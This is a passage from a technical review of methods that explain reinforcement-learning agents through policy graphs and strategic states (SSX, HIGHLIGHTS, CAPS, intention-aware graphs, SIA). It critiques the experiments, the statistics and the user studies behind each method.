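Dash trained every agent for 500 episodes, which is very little practice. The open 8 × 8 grid has 4,032 pairs of start and goal, and the agents had fewer than eight episodes per goal. The 12 × 12 grid has 20,592 pairs, and the agents had between three and four episodes per goal. An ordinary shortest-path program would solve every pair on either grid at once, so the failures are failures of learning. Many of the loops might disappear with more training, but the experiments can't show which ones would last because no agent trained for longer.

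The 54.1% figure should therefore not be read as a typical rate for trained agents. The proof about zero support and the division into basins do not depend on the amount of training, but they do require a greedy policy, a finite set of states and movement between neighbouring cells, which Dash lists as limitations. The first step of the argument fails in a video game with a randomly moving opponent, because one state can then have several successors even when the agent's choice is fixed.

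## Experiments in games too large to list

In Four Rooms, the state was only the agent's position, so the graph had at most 121 nodes. In games with keys, food or opponents, the state must include these too, because they affect what happens next. A small Pac-Man board with 30 pieces of food has 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of eaten and uneaten food, before counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghost. A table of the most likely paths between all pairs of these states would have about 10¹⁸ entries.

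Luss and colleagues therefore build a smaller graph of the states within N moves of one starting state. SSX finds clusters and strategic states only within this graph. This gives a local explanation, which describes what the agent tends to do over the next few moves from that state.

### How fast the neighbourhood grows

If every state offers M moves, there are Mᴺ sequences of N moves, and in the worst case each one ends in a different state. The caption of the growth chart mistakenly gives Nᴹ, which grows much more slowly. The paper is also inconsistent about M. The main text gives Pac-Man five actions, while the appendix gets seven by adding Pac-Man's four actions to the ghost's three. These should be multiplied, so each board has at most 12 successors.

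Luss and colleagues measured how the number of states actually grew with N in their small Pac-Man, averaging over 100 random samples for each N from 1 to 10. It grew roughly as it would in a game with two or three actions per move, because many sequences end on the same board, for example when Pac-Man and the ghost step away and come back. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| N | 2 per move | 3 per move | 5 per move | 12 per move |
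|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 15,625 | 3.0 million |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 390,625 | 430 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 9.8 million | 62 billion |

The measured size of the neighbourhood still grows exponentially with the number of moves. Each extra move doubles or triples the number of states, which multiplies the number of pairs of states by four to nine. A larger board does not enlarge the neighbourhood much.

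To save time, SSX can estimate the out-path counts from a random sample of the states outside each cluster. In Pac-Man, this halved the counting time and shifted Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state by less than one cell on average. The time saved is too small to offset the time added by increasing N by even one move.

### What the cut-off can hide or promote

A state can count as a bottleneck only if the graph includes states beyond it. In the nine-state example, a small N therefore hides the bottleneck B. Starting from S with N = 2, the graph contains S, J, A and the three b states, but neither B nor the rewards. With N = 3, it gains R1 and B. A viewer would then see R1 as the only reward, although the agent ends 60% of its episodes in R2. B has no successor in this graph, so no path leaves the cluster {b1, b2, b3, B} and B scores 0. With N = 4, R2 appears and B's score rises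 to 3.

The cut-off can also make an ordinary state look important. Suppose the agent always walks from one end of a long corridor to the other. With N = 6, the graph contains cells 0 to 6. If SSX splits them into cells 0–3 and cells 4–6, cell 3 lies on nine paths out of the first cluster, more than any other cell in it. With N = 10 and a split after cell 5, cell 5 gets the highest score instead, although neither cell differs from its neighbours in layout or in what the agent does there.

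States at the edge are also a problem, because some of their arrows lead out of the graph. Suppose the agent in one such state goes forward with probability 0.95 and turns back with probability 0.05. If the program deletes the forward arrow and rescales the rest to sum to 1, turning back becomes certain, and unlikely routes through that state look likely. Luss and colleagues do not describe how they treat these arrows, or which state they use in place of the goal when the goal is outside the neighbourhood. A simple precaution is to repeat the analysis with a larger N and distrust any strategic state that changes.

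### Fetching a key and opening a door

Luss and colleagues first applied the local version to Door-Key, a game with two rooms, a closed door between them and a goal in the second room. They trained one policy for a locked door, where the agent must fetch a key, and another for an unlocked door. Each policy is a neural network with three convolutional layers and two linear layers. The agent sees a 7 × 7 area in front of it, except where walls block the view.

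They generated one successful run in each version and applied SSX at three points along it, with N set to 6. For each point, they showed one cluster and its strategic state:

| Point in the run | Locked door | Unlocked door |
|---|---|---|
| First | Looking for the key | Looking for the door |
| Second | Getting the key | Going through the door |
| Third | Opening the door with the key | Going to the goal |

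These are sensible intermediate goals, but differences between the worlds alone could explain why the columns differ. When the door is locked, every successful agent has to get the key, so having the key is a landmark of the task. A more informative test would put the agent trained with the locked door in the unlocked version. If it still fetched the key, the explanation should show that habit, which a map of the world could not reveal.

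The cut-off also affects the first row. Luss and colleagues acknowledge that the starting state limits how close to the key the strategic state can be. In the unlocked version, the strategic state has the agent facing the door from a distance. Luss and colleagues say it is not closer because the strategic state explains the policy, not human intuition. That explanation would fit any state the method chose, including one chosen because of the cut-off.

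### One Pac-Man board, two rewards

The two Pac-Man agents allow a fairer comparison because they play on the same 10 × 7 board. One is rewarded for food and the other for catching the ghost, which Pac-Man can do only after eating a pill. Each agent's network has two convolutional and two linear layers.

The strategic states of the food agent show Pac-Man eating food, ignoring the pill and keeping away from the ghost. In one example, Pac-Man goes for food even though the ghost is already edible. The strategic states of the hunting agent show Pac-Man eating the pill, moving towards an edible ghost, or staying away from the pill while a dangerous ghost is near it. These differences reflect the agents' training, although the food agent also had a direct reason to ignore the pill because, according to the appendix, eating it gave a negative reward.

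The pictures show only a selection of examples, with two clusters per scenario and one strategic state for each cluster, although the settings list five strategic states. Luss and colleagues also knew each agent's reward when they described the boards, so their descriptions are weaker evidence than the answers of people who had to guess it.

The size of the graphs behind these pictures is unclear. The text of both the preprint and the AAAI version gives N as 8, but the list of settings in the preprint's appendix gives 6. At the measured growth rate, a graph with N = 8 would have four to nine times as many states as one with N = 6.

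### Pong without access to the opponent

Luss and colleagues had to estimate the path likelihoods in Pong by simulation because the program has no access to the rule that controls the opponent's paddle, whereas in Pac-Man it can list the ghost's possible moves. Their policy was a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained for 50,000 episodes until it outperformed the opponent. They set N to 8.

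Luss and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the first, the ball is heading for the upper wall and the opponent is in the upper half of the screen. In the strategic state, the agent's paddle is near the bottom, which they interpret as waiting to see where the opponent goes before choosing an angle. In the second, both paddles are in the upper half and the agent stays above the ball, which they interpret as preparing to hit it downwards, away from the opponent. The graph supports their claim about where the paddle goes, but the purpose is a guess, because an agent that kept its paddle near the bottom out of habit would look the same.

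Simulation can also miss moves. If the program simulates 20 moves from a state, it has a 36% chance of missing a successor that has probability 0.05. Luss and colleagues do not report how many moves they simulated.

### How much the strategic states move

Luss and colleagues tested how much the cut-off matters by running SSX with N from 3 to 6 on several starting boards from a run of the hunting agent. For each starting board, they compared the main strategic state of its cluster across the values of N. The table gives the average distances between these states. For Pac-Man and the ghost, these are straight-line distances in cells. For food, the distance between two boards is the square root of the number of cells where only one of them has food.

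| Values of N compared | Pac-Man | Ghost | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 0.57 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.78 | 2.23 | 0.93 |
| 3 and 6 | 1.14 | 2.59 | 0.84 |

Luss and colleagues note that the distances generally grow with the difference in N, and that the ghost moves more because it moves at random. In the first three rows, each extra move changes the strategic state more than the one before, in all three columns. The changes should get smaller if the state were settling down as the neighbourhood grew. The test stops at N = 6, so it does not cover the Pac-Man pictures if they used N = 8.

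The ghost's displacement can still be a problem even though the ghost moves randomly. The hunting agent should act differently when the ghost is beside the pill than when it is two or three cells away, so a viewer could draw different conclusions from the two strategic states.

In a second test, they removed three random pieces of food from each starting board, ten times per board. Pac-Man's position in the strategic state moved by 0.63 cells on average and the ghost's by 1.61. The food distance was 1.32, which they describe as close to three pieces, but three pieces would give √3 ≈ 1.73 and two would give √2 ≈ 1.41. If these boards also came from the hunting agent, as in the first test, the change was mild, since that agent gets no reward for food, and the food agent would have been a harder test.

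These numbers are hard to judge because Luss and colleagues don't report what randomly chosen states would have scored. On an open floor, which gives a rough idea, two cells chosen at random within one move of the same starting cell are 1.09 cells apart on average, compared with 1.85 within two moves and 2.59 within three. Pac-Man's 1.14 is therefore much better than random choices from the whole neighbourhood would be, but about the same as random choices within one move. The ghost's 2.59 happens to match random choices within three moves. Walls would change these figures, and the fairest comparison would draw random boards from the same clusters that SSX used.

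Even a good score would not show that the strategic states are informative. A method that always chose the starting board would get a perfect 0 on every comparison in the table without revealing anything about the policy.

### States where a mistake is costly

A different way to pick important states is to ask where the choice of action matters most. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, does this to summarise an agent in short video clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its importance measure as

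I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), over all actions a

where Q(s,a) is again the expected return after taking action a in state s. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent, keeps the states with the highest importance, and shows each with the moves around it. Because the top states can be nearly identical, a variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

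The measure gives a high score to a state where one action is disastrous and the rest are equally good. If four actions have values of 10, 10, 10 and −100, the importance is 110, although the agent only has to avoid the last one. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a version that subtracts the second-best value instead of the worst, which gives 0 here.

If the agent can choose freely at J in the nine-state example, both versions give J an importance of 0, for the same reason that StateMask and VIPER's weighting miss it. Conversely, a cell beside a pit can be very important even if the agent always walks straight past it and no routes divide there. Importance measures what would happen if the agent acted differently, which the policy graph does not show.

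Luss and colleagues tried the measure on two scenarios for each Pac-Man agent. For the food agent, the most important boards had Pac-Man right beside the pill, because eating it would cost reward. For the hunting agent, Pac-Man was close to the ghost, and in one case risked being caught if it moved left. They argue correctly that such boards are poor intermediate goals, but HIGHLIGHTS was not designed to find goals. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), HIGHLIGHTS clips helped viewers judge which of three Pac-Man agents played best. The four examples show that the two methods select different boards, but not which selection would help a viewer more.

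### Continuous movement and longer tasks

A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so the robot may never be in exactly the same state twice. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) points out that the policy and the environment are hard to estimate reliably in continuous spaces. It describes states by facts that people define in advance. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies this approach to driving.

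An algorithm can also find the groups. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) analysed a trained policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose state consists of 17 numbers. They recorded 5,000 steps, placed similar states close together on a two-dimensional map, and clustered them. They tried between 2 and 20 clusters and chose ten, the number that made the next cluster most predictable. They call these clusters phases.

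Every phase except phase 5, in which the runner is in the air, led to one particular phase more than 70% of the time. Of the 546 steps from phase 5, 276 led to phase 0 and 244 to phase 6. Going to phase 0 completes a cycle of six phases, while going to phase 6 adds another landing and jump before the return to phase 0.

Yasui and colleagues suggest that the policy switches between the two routes according to how fast the body is rotating. The split is probably not random, because their training algorithm produces a policy with one action per state and the simulator's physics is deterministic. The exact states should therefore form a functional graph, with one successor each. Phase 5 seems to have two successors because it groups states that differ in details such as rotation speed. The longer route may also be a recovery from a bad jump, since Yasui and colleagues describe it as what happens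 when the agent fails to return to phase 0.

The method did not carry over to two other simulated walkers, Ant and Walker2D. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026) traces this partly to the rule for choosing the number of clusters. If the agent stays in the same large cluster for many steps, the next cluster is easy to predict, but the graph shows little. The revised method groups steps by their actions and next states as well, and scores a set of clusters by

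Σ wᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) max Pᵢⱼ, taking the maximum over all phases j other than i

Here wᵢ is the share of steps in phase i and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from phase i to phase j. The score rose from 0.174 to 0.462 for Ant, but only from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D. Part of the increase comes from the revised method using this score to choose the number of clusters. A regular gait can also have a low score. If the walker stayed in each phase on 85% of steps and always left for the same next phase, the score would be 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, even though the order of phases never varied. Removing the steps where the walker stays in the same phase, as with the most likely paths, would raise the score to 1.

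Agents that use large language models raise the same problem with text. *GraphACM* (2026) merged 60 actions from ten successful runs of a household task into 11 states. The runs split evenly at the first move, then all met at one countertop and continued identically, which makes the countertop a must-pass state for those ten runs. Automatic grouping can also create false bottlenecks. For example, *Divergent Paths* (2026) puts every step that fits no cluster into one extra state, so unrelated routes may appear to meet there.

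*TraceGraph* (2026) links similar steps from many runs into a graph and finds articulation points, nodes whose removal would disconnect part of the graph. Human judges found a change of strategy or phase at 82 of 100 crossings of these points, 4.6 times the rate for random pairs of consecutive steps. The SSX experiments lack this kind of random comparison. Because the graph combines runs from several models and its links represent similarity, its bottlenecks describe the task more than any one agent's policy.

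## Graphs estimated from recorded behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could run the policy in any state they chose. An auditor may have nothing but a log, which records the states an agent passed through and perhaps the actions it took. A log is still enough to estimate a policy graph, by counting moves and dividing by visits:

f(s,s′) ≈ (number of recorded moves from s to s′) / (number of recorded moves from s)

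If the log of the nine-state example contains 50 moves out of J, and 22 of them lead to A, the estimate for that arrow is 0.44, close to the true 0.4. If the log also includes actions, the same counting gives separate estimates of the agent's choices and the world's responses, which the table f merges.

Counting works only if states recur, so the analyst must first group continuous readings, such as a car's position and speed. The groups can come from a clustering algorithm or from predicates, which are statements such as "a pedestrian is ahead" that are true or false in each state. Large groups may mix situations in which the agent behaves differently, while small groups have too few visits to give reliable estimates.

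### Grouping states by value or similarity

Topin and Veloso's Abstracted Policy Graphs, from *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states that have the same action and a similar expected return. The log can come from training, but the method also needs the finished policy and its value function V, which estimates the return from each state. It works as follows:

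1. Discard every recorded move where the finished policy would choose a different action.
2. Put the remaining states into groups, one for each action.
3. Find the yes-or-no feature with the largest effect on V within any group, and split that group by that feature.
4. Repeat step 3 until no feature has an effect above a chosen threshold.
5. Count the moves between groups.

The effect of a feature is (q₀ − q₁)√(p₀p₁), where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of V without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states without and with it. If half the states in a group include a key, and V averages 10 with the key and 4 without it, the effect has size 6 × 0.5 = 3.

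Grouping by value can hide a branch that an observer wants to see. Suppose the agent in the nine-state example always chooses "forward", and the environment decides what follows J. Both regions give the same undiscounted reward, so all seven non-terminal states have the same action and value. The method would put them in a single node, and the graph would not show that the agent can end up in either of two places.

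Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing game in which an agent makes items out of other items. With 15 items, the game has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 states. The method correctly identified which features mattered in a state more than 93% of the time when the log covered only 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time when it covered 80%. The graphs also stayed small, as the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items when the number of states rose from 32 to about a billion.

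CAPS, which Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) describe in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, needs at most 500 recorded time steps, along with the agent's value function and a measure of how random its choices are. It trains a decision tree to tell the recorded states from artificial ones scattered evenly over the same space. The branches that contain mostly real states become the clusters, and cutting the tree higher or lower gives a coarser or finer graph. CAPS picks the height that minimises the sum of three terms:

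- the error in the values that the graph implies for its clusters
- the average randomness of the actions within a cluster
- a penalty for each cluster

(The printed formula for the first term leaves out the reward for the move itself. In a task that costs one point per step, even a perfect graph would therefore have an error of 1.)

CAPS adds plain-language descriptions only after it has formed the clusters, so the descriptions don't affect the arrows. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, the graph shows the agent rocking back and forth at the bottom. Once it is high on the left slope, it stops accelerating and lets momentum carry it towards the goal.

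Liu and colleagues checked the graphs by running each agent for about 2,000 steps and measuring how often its action matched the one the graph predicted. CAPS matched or outperformed two earlier methods, including Topin and Veloso's, in four of five tasks. The test does not check whether the graph correctly shows where each action leads, so a graph could score well and still show wrong routes.

### Scoring how likely a goal is

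*Intention-aware policy graphs* needs no access to the agent's network, values or rewards. The analyst supplies the predicates and a list of hypothetical "desires", each of which is a set of states and an action to take there. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make onion soup, the desire to serve soup is to choose "interact" while holding soup and facing the service counter. The score for a desire d from a state s is

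I(s) = Σ P(route) × P(desired action in the route's last state), over all routes from s to a state where d can be fulfilled

Each route ends the first time the agent fulfils the desire. The score is therefore a reach probability, with the desired action in place of the reward region. A high score means the outcome is likely, but not necessarily that the agent is aiming for it.

The method attributes an intention to the agent wherever the score reaches a threshold, and reports the share of time with an attributed intention and the average score during that time. In the nine-state example, suppose the desires are to reach R1 and to reach R2. With a threshold of 0.5, every step has an attributed intention, and the higher of the two scores at each step averages 0.78. With a threshold of 0.7, the average rises to 1, but only 44% of steps have an attributed intention. S and J no longer have one,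 so the explanation covers only the steps after the outcome is settled.

For Overcooked, the graphs came from 1,500 recorded episodes of up to 400 steps per agent. At a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time, and its average score was 91%. An agent that acted at random also had a high average score, but that score came from states that made up less than 0.1% of its time, so the average is of little use without the share of time it covers.

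The graphs also revealed a failure that the team's score did not show. In one kitchen, an agent that imitated human players and an agent trained as its partner scored about 102 points together. The graph showed that the partner never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the listed desires, and that the imitator had done all the work.

The average score is calculated from the graph's arrows and is not a measured success rate. If those arrows combine into routes that never happen, the score contains the same error. A more independent check would be to set some episodes aside and count how often the agent fulfilled a desire in them after the score passed the threshold.

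### Twenty-second driving scenes

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* applied the method to 830 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and has 40 frames, for roughly 33,000 frames in all. The eleven predicates, such as speed, position in the lane and whether a pedestrian is ahead, allow 122,880 combinations, nearly four for every frame. Many of these must be rare or impossible, and the paper does not report how many became nodes.

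At a threshold of 0.5, the vehicle had some attributed intention 75.7% of the time, with an average score of 92.0%. Most of the driving was straightforward, and lane keeping was the only common intention. Because the scenes are so short, a long route through the graph may combine pieces of several scenes into a path that no single drive followed.

Some of the categories also need careful interpretation. The paper treats "ignore stop sign" as an unsafe desire and attributes it 3.2% of the time. The vehicle fulfils this desire if it does anything other than brake or stop while driving near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light. A car that rolls forward for half a second and then brakes therefore counts as both ignoring the sign and approaching it properly.

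The researchers found an error in the data only by comparing the graph with the original recording. In one scene, the vehicle began to move left soon after joining a main road, but the graph showed the intention to change lanes only later. They traced the delay to a lane divider that was on the road but missing from the dataset's map.

### Agents that control mobile networks

*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use forecasts to manage mobile networks. One agent chooses the quality of a streamed video, another schedules users on a large antenna array, and a third divides radio capacity among types of traffic.

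SIA builds a separate graph for each measurement, such as throughput (the rate at which data arrives). A node combines the direction of the latest change (three options), the current level (five) and the forecast trend (three), so each graph has at most 45 nodes. A single graph for six measurements could have 45⁶, or about 8 billion. This reduction in size depends on treating the measurements as independent, so neither the throughput graph nor the buffer graph can represent a rule such as lowering the video quality only when throughput is falling and the buffer is nearly empty. The levels are also percentiles that SIA updates as conditions change, so the same "high" throughput node may represent one speed in the morning and another in the evening.

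Jabbari and colleagues also draw an overview graph with the agent's actions as nodes. A streaming agent with forecasts kept the video at 2,850 kilobits per second for the next segment 80.65% of the time, compared with 62.5% for an agent without forecasts. The agent with forecasts also spent 11.0% of its time at the highest quality, compared with 2.8% for the other agent.

The scheduling agent's graph seemed to reveal a flaw. The agent most often gave all resources to the users with the best connections, which earned an average reward of 0.73, although giving them 85% earned 0.80. Jabbari and colleagues blame the reward's fairness term, which depends on all the data sent so far and soon stays near its maximum whatever the agent does.

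The formula makes this plausible, but the two averages are weak evidence for it because they come from different situations. Only 17% of time steps had more than one group of users, so the agent often had nobody else to serve. The averages don't show that the agent would have earned more by giving away 15% at the same moment. Retraining the agent with a corrected reward would be a better test.

SIA's best-known improvement, a 9% higher video bitrate, came from an analysis of mutual information rather than from a policy graph. Jabbari and colleagues measured the mutual information between the agent's actions and its inputs, which is how much one reveals about the other. The agent's bandwidth data included four forecast steps, but its throughput data stopped at the present, and the agent seemed to rely on the wrong part of the throughput data. They gave the inputs a common time span and retrained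 the agent. Its bitrate was then 9.0% higher than that of the agent without forecasts, up from 1.8% higher before the redesign. The new agent also received forecasts of throughput and delay, from a different forecasting model, so the common time span may explain only part of the gain.

### Moves that the log missed

Suppose an agent leaves a room by the window on 1% of visits and by the door on the rest. The probability that a log of 100 visits includes no window exit is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A graph estimated from such a log would have no arrow for the window, so the door would look like a must-pass state, meaning one that every path goes through. The missing arrow would barely affect the most likely path or the reach probabilities.

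It takes 299 visits to bring the chance of missing the window below 5%. If the agent used the door on all n recorded visits, the 95% upper limit on how often it leaves another way is about 3/n. After 100 such visits, an analyst can say that the agent probably avoids the door no more than 3% of the time, but not that it always uses the door. These estimates depend on the number of visits to the room, not the length of the log. If CAPS divided its 500 steps evenly among ten clusters, each would have 50 visits, and the chance of missing an arrow taken on 1% of visits would be 61%.

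In a small sample, the less likely of two common outcomes can also appear more often. In the nine-state example, the agent reaches R2 in 60% of episodes, but in a log of 20 episodes there is a 13% chance that more episodes end in R1 than in R2. With 100 episodes, the chance is below 2%.

An interval on each arrow would show the reader how uncertain its estimated probability is. An estimate of 0.4 from 100 independent visits has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and halving its width takes four times as many visits. Successive frames of a drive are not independent, since five seconds behind one pedestrian produce ten nearly identical frames. A safer way to get intervals is to draw whole episodes at random from the log, with repeats, rebuild the graph, and do this many times to see how much its numbers vary. This takes more computing time, and it never produces an arrow that the log lacks,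 so missing arrows still need the 3/n limit.

### Routes that never happened

More data does not help if the nodes themselves are wrong. Suppose the log contains 100 episodes that run X, M, P and 100 that run Y, M, Q. The graph has one node for M, with an arrow of probability 0.5 to P and another to Q. Each arrow is correct, but together they form routes that the agent never took:

| Route | Recorded episodes | Episodes predicted by the graph |
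|---|---|---|
| X, M, P | 100 | 50 |
| X, M, Q | 0 | 50 |
| Y, M, P | 0 | 50 |
| Y, M, Q | 100 | 50 |

M also looks like a branching state, although the outcome was settled before the agent reached it. The agent may remember where it came from, or M may combine two situations that differ in something the predicates leave out, such as whether the agent has a key. SIA's streaming agent, for example, receives the last eight throughput measurements, while a node in the throughput graph includes only the latest change, the level and the forecast.

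Leaving out one predicate can greatly change how well a graph works as a policy, as results from Overcooked show. *Intention-aware policy graphs* compared four descriptions of the state and used each graph as a policy, sampling actions from its recorded probabilities. In a kitchen where the two cooks have to pass things over a counter, one original pair scored an average of 108 points. The replacement agent lost all 108 when its graph omitted the partner's position, and none when the position was added. The intention scores for the four descriptions were nearly the same, which is a good reason not to judge a graph by those scores alone.

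Running the graph as a policy requires a simulator, but comparing two-step frequencies, as in the table, requires only the log. The expected count for each pair of successive moves is the number of arrivals at the middle state from the first state, multiplied by the estimated probability of the second move. A large gap between the expected and recorded counts shows that the middle state mixes different situations. The test needs many examples of each pair, and a large graph will produce some gaps by chance. With 50 nodes, three successors each and a 5% error rate, about 22 of the 450 pairs would fail even if the graph were right.

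The usual repair is to add history to the state. Splitting M into "M after X" and "M after Y" removes the false routes. But if every node has four predecessors, one step of history can create four times as many nodes, each with a quarter of the visits, which makes missing arrows more common. One step may also be too few. If the episodes ran X, L, M, P and Y, L, M, Q, the agent would always arrive at M from L, so one step of history would not split M, and the two-step test would not detect the problem. Detecting it would require comparing longer sequences.

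Topin and Veloso did a longer test of this kind, using their graphs to predict the agent's actions, rather than its routes, several steps ahead. They compared the predictions with the true distribution. In deterministic versions of the manufacturing game the predictions were consistently correct, while in two random versions accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps grew. They conclude that the Markov assumption is reasonable, and the gradual decline in this game is consistent with that. But actions are easier to predict than routes, because the agent may take the same action in two different places.

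### Agents that keep learning

A log can also combine several versions of an agent. Suppose the agent always went from M to P during its first 100 episodes and, after more training, always went from M to Q in another 100. The combined graph would give each arrow a probability of 0.5, although neither version varied its choice. A two-step test would miss this if the agent always reached M from X. Splitting the log by date and comparing the two graphs would reveal the change, but each graph would use only half the data. In a game with several players, a partner that is still learning causes the same problem even if the agent's policy is fixed.

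Topin and Veloso first discard moves that the finished policy would not make, but the remaining data still depend on which states earlier policies visited. Suppose a group contains one cell beside a door and another far from it, and the agent mostly visited the far cell early in training. The estimated probability of reaching the door from that group will then be too low for the finished agent, even if it would make every remaining move.

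### Situations missing from the log

The graph has no counts for a state the agent never visited, so it contains no information about what the agent would do there. Even after the 1,500 recorded episodes of Overcooked, one agent in a new run reached a state that was not in its graph. The agent was holding soup beside the service counter, with an onion on the counter in front of it, and it alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning round.

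*Intention-aware policy graphs* suggests one remedy, which is to use the most similar known state, the one with the fewest differing predicates. This is a guess, and in the Overcooked case the most similar known state might well have been one in which the agent served the soup.

Gaps also affect SIA's optional module for improving an agent's decisions. The module looks up which action earned the highest reward in the past for a given current and forecast state, and replaces the agent's choice if the expected gain is large enough. It raised the reward by 25.7% for the agent that divides radio capacity and by 12.0% for the scheduling agent. These gains show that the recorded rewards are useful, but they don't show that the graph describes the agent accurately. If the graph has no recorded reward for the agent's own choice, the algorithm counts it as zero, so it may reject an action only because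 it is rare. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs are sparse at first and suggest filling them from older logs, though those logs may come from different network conditions.

A missing behaviour is also easy to misread as avoidance. In night scenes from nuScenes, the graph never attributed the desires "approach stop sign" or "ignore stop sign" to the vehicle. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* lists possible reasons, including poor vision at night, wrong labels and a lack of stop signs where the night scenes took place. Both desires apply when the vehicle is moving near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light, and together they cover every action, so at least one would score 0.5 or more in any such state. The night log therefore seems to contain no such states, so it can't show how the vehicle behaves at a stop sign in the dark.

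### Coarser and finer graphs

Comparing graphs at several levels of detail can show which features depend on the grouping, as the most likely path does in the nine-state example. CAPS makes such comparisons easy because one tree provides all the levels. The SIA paper reports that fewer than three levels per measurement gave explanations that were too general, while more than seven left the graphs with too little data for longer.

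No single statistic identifies the right level of detail. In one Overcooked kitchen, adding details about the partner reduced the uncertainty about an agent's next action from 1.46 to 1.31 bits, but raised the uncertainty about the next state from 0.52 to 0.90 bits. Minimising uncertainty about actions can also group the wrong states together. *Intention-aware policy graphs* describes an agent at a traffic light that moves forward only on green, always turns left on yellow, and picks one of three other moves at random on red. Grouping yellow with green gives lower average uncertainty than grouping yellow with red, because green is rare and the agent acts randomly on red. But grouping yellow with green hides the only moment when the choice of action earns a reward.

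A bottleneck that appears at every level is less likely to be an accident of one grouping, but it can still be false if all the levels omit the same fact. For example, if none of the graphs includes where the agent came from, M will look like a branching state in all of them.

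## What people learn from these explanations

People can learn very little from a policy graph even when it matches an agent's behaviour exactly. To find out what people learn from an explanation, researchers have to test it on them. They can set participants a task, such as predicting where the agent will go, or ask whether the explanation seemed clear and complete, though people who are pleased with an explanation can still do the task badly.

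### Eat or hunt

Luss and colleagues ran a user study of SSX with the two Pac-Man agents from their experiments, one trained to eat food and the other to catch the ghost. The instructions described both objectives. Each question showed an explanation of one agent, and the participant answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear". Each participant got twenty questions, ten with SSX explanations and ten with explanations from a method called Viper-D, and each set of ten was split evenly between the two agents. The form called the methods "type A" and "type B" and began with a worked example of each.

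For this study, Luss and colleagues made Viper-D, a visual form of the decision-tree method VIPER. It showed five rules in words, with three boards that highlighted where Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill could be under a rule. An SSX explanation consisted of rows of complete game boards. Each row was one cluster, and the last board in the row, which had a pink background, was the strategic state.

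The study received 37 responses from people with quantitative or technical backgrounds, not all of them AI experts. Luss and colleagues removed five probable duplicates after identical answers had twice arrived within 30 seconds, leaving 32. Participants identified the agent correctly more often with SSX than with Viper-D (paired t-test, p = 0.01), though the two accuracies appear only in a bar chart. They marked fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations "Unclear", compared with more than 25% of the Viper-D ones.

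At the end, participants rated each type of explanation from 1 to 5 for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding. SSX scored higher on all four, with p-values below 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The p-values roughly indicate how consistent these advantages were. If the first test compared each person's two scores, p = 0.01 with 32 people corresponds to a t statistic of about 2.74, or an average advantage of 2.74/√32 ≈ 0.49 standard deviations of the individual differences. If those differences followed a bell curve, about 69% of people would do better with SSX than with Viper-D. The same calculation for the ratings gives an average advantage of at least 0.89 standard deviations, so people differed less in which explanation they preferred than in which one helped them more.

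The "Unclear" option also affects the accuracies. If "Unclear" answers counted as wrong, they lowered Viper-D's accuracy by more than 25 percentage points and SSX's by fewer than 5. If participants had been required to guess instead, and half of those guesses had been correct, Viper-D would have gained more than 12.5 points and SSX less than 2.5, so the gap would have shrunk by more than 10 points. Part of SSX's measured advantage may therefore be that participants were more willing to answer, which has some value but is different from knowing what the agent does.

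### What the comparison leaves open

Participants had to decide whether the agent was after food, but only SSX showed on the board which food had been eaten. The colour key in the instructions lists eaten and uneaten food only for the SSX boards, and Viper-D had no board for food. The instructions also called the pink board the "target state", so participants did not have to work out that it was meant as a goal.

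SSX may therefore have done better because of its complete boards, its labels or its choice of strategic states, and the study can't separate these. A further study could test the choice of strategic states by keeping the format but putting the pink background on a random board from the same cluster. If people did equally well, the choice of states would not be what helped them. Participants with no explanation could only guess, and would get about half the answers right. A group that watched a short, unselected clip of play would be a more demanding comparison, because an observer could watch such a clip without any explanation method.

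Luss and colleagues did not compare against methods that select clips of play, such as HIGHLIGHTS, partly because these methods require estimates of the expected return for each action. But they made such estimates for the Pac-Man examples in their appendix, so they could have made the comparison in that game.

The task was also easier than the one an outside observer usually faces. Participants knew that the agent had one of two objectives, and a single board could be enough to tell which. If Pac-Man ate the pill, the agent was probably the hunter, because the food agent lost reward for doing that. An observer checking an unfamiliar agent has no list of possible objectives, and the agent may behave in a way that nobody anticipated. For example, an agent that ate the pill and then ignored the ghost would fit neither objective.

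SSX describes what an agent tends to do over the next few moves, but Luss and colleagues say they used it to convey the agent's general goal because the suitable rival methods explain whole policies. The study supports the claim that people can recognise one of two known objectives from SSX boards, at least for these two agents. Someone who correctly answers "Hunt" may still not know which way Pac-Man will go round the next wall, and the study did not test whether the boards help people predict a route.

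### Which waypoints people choose

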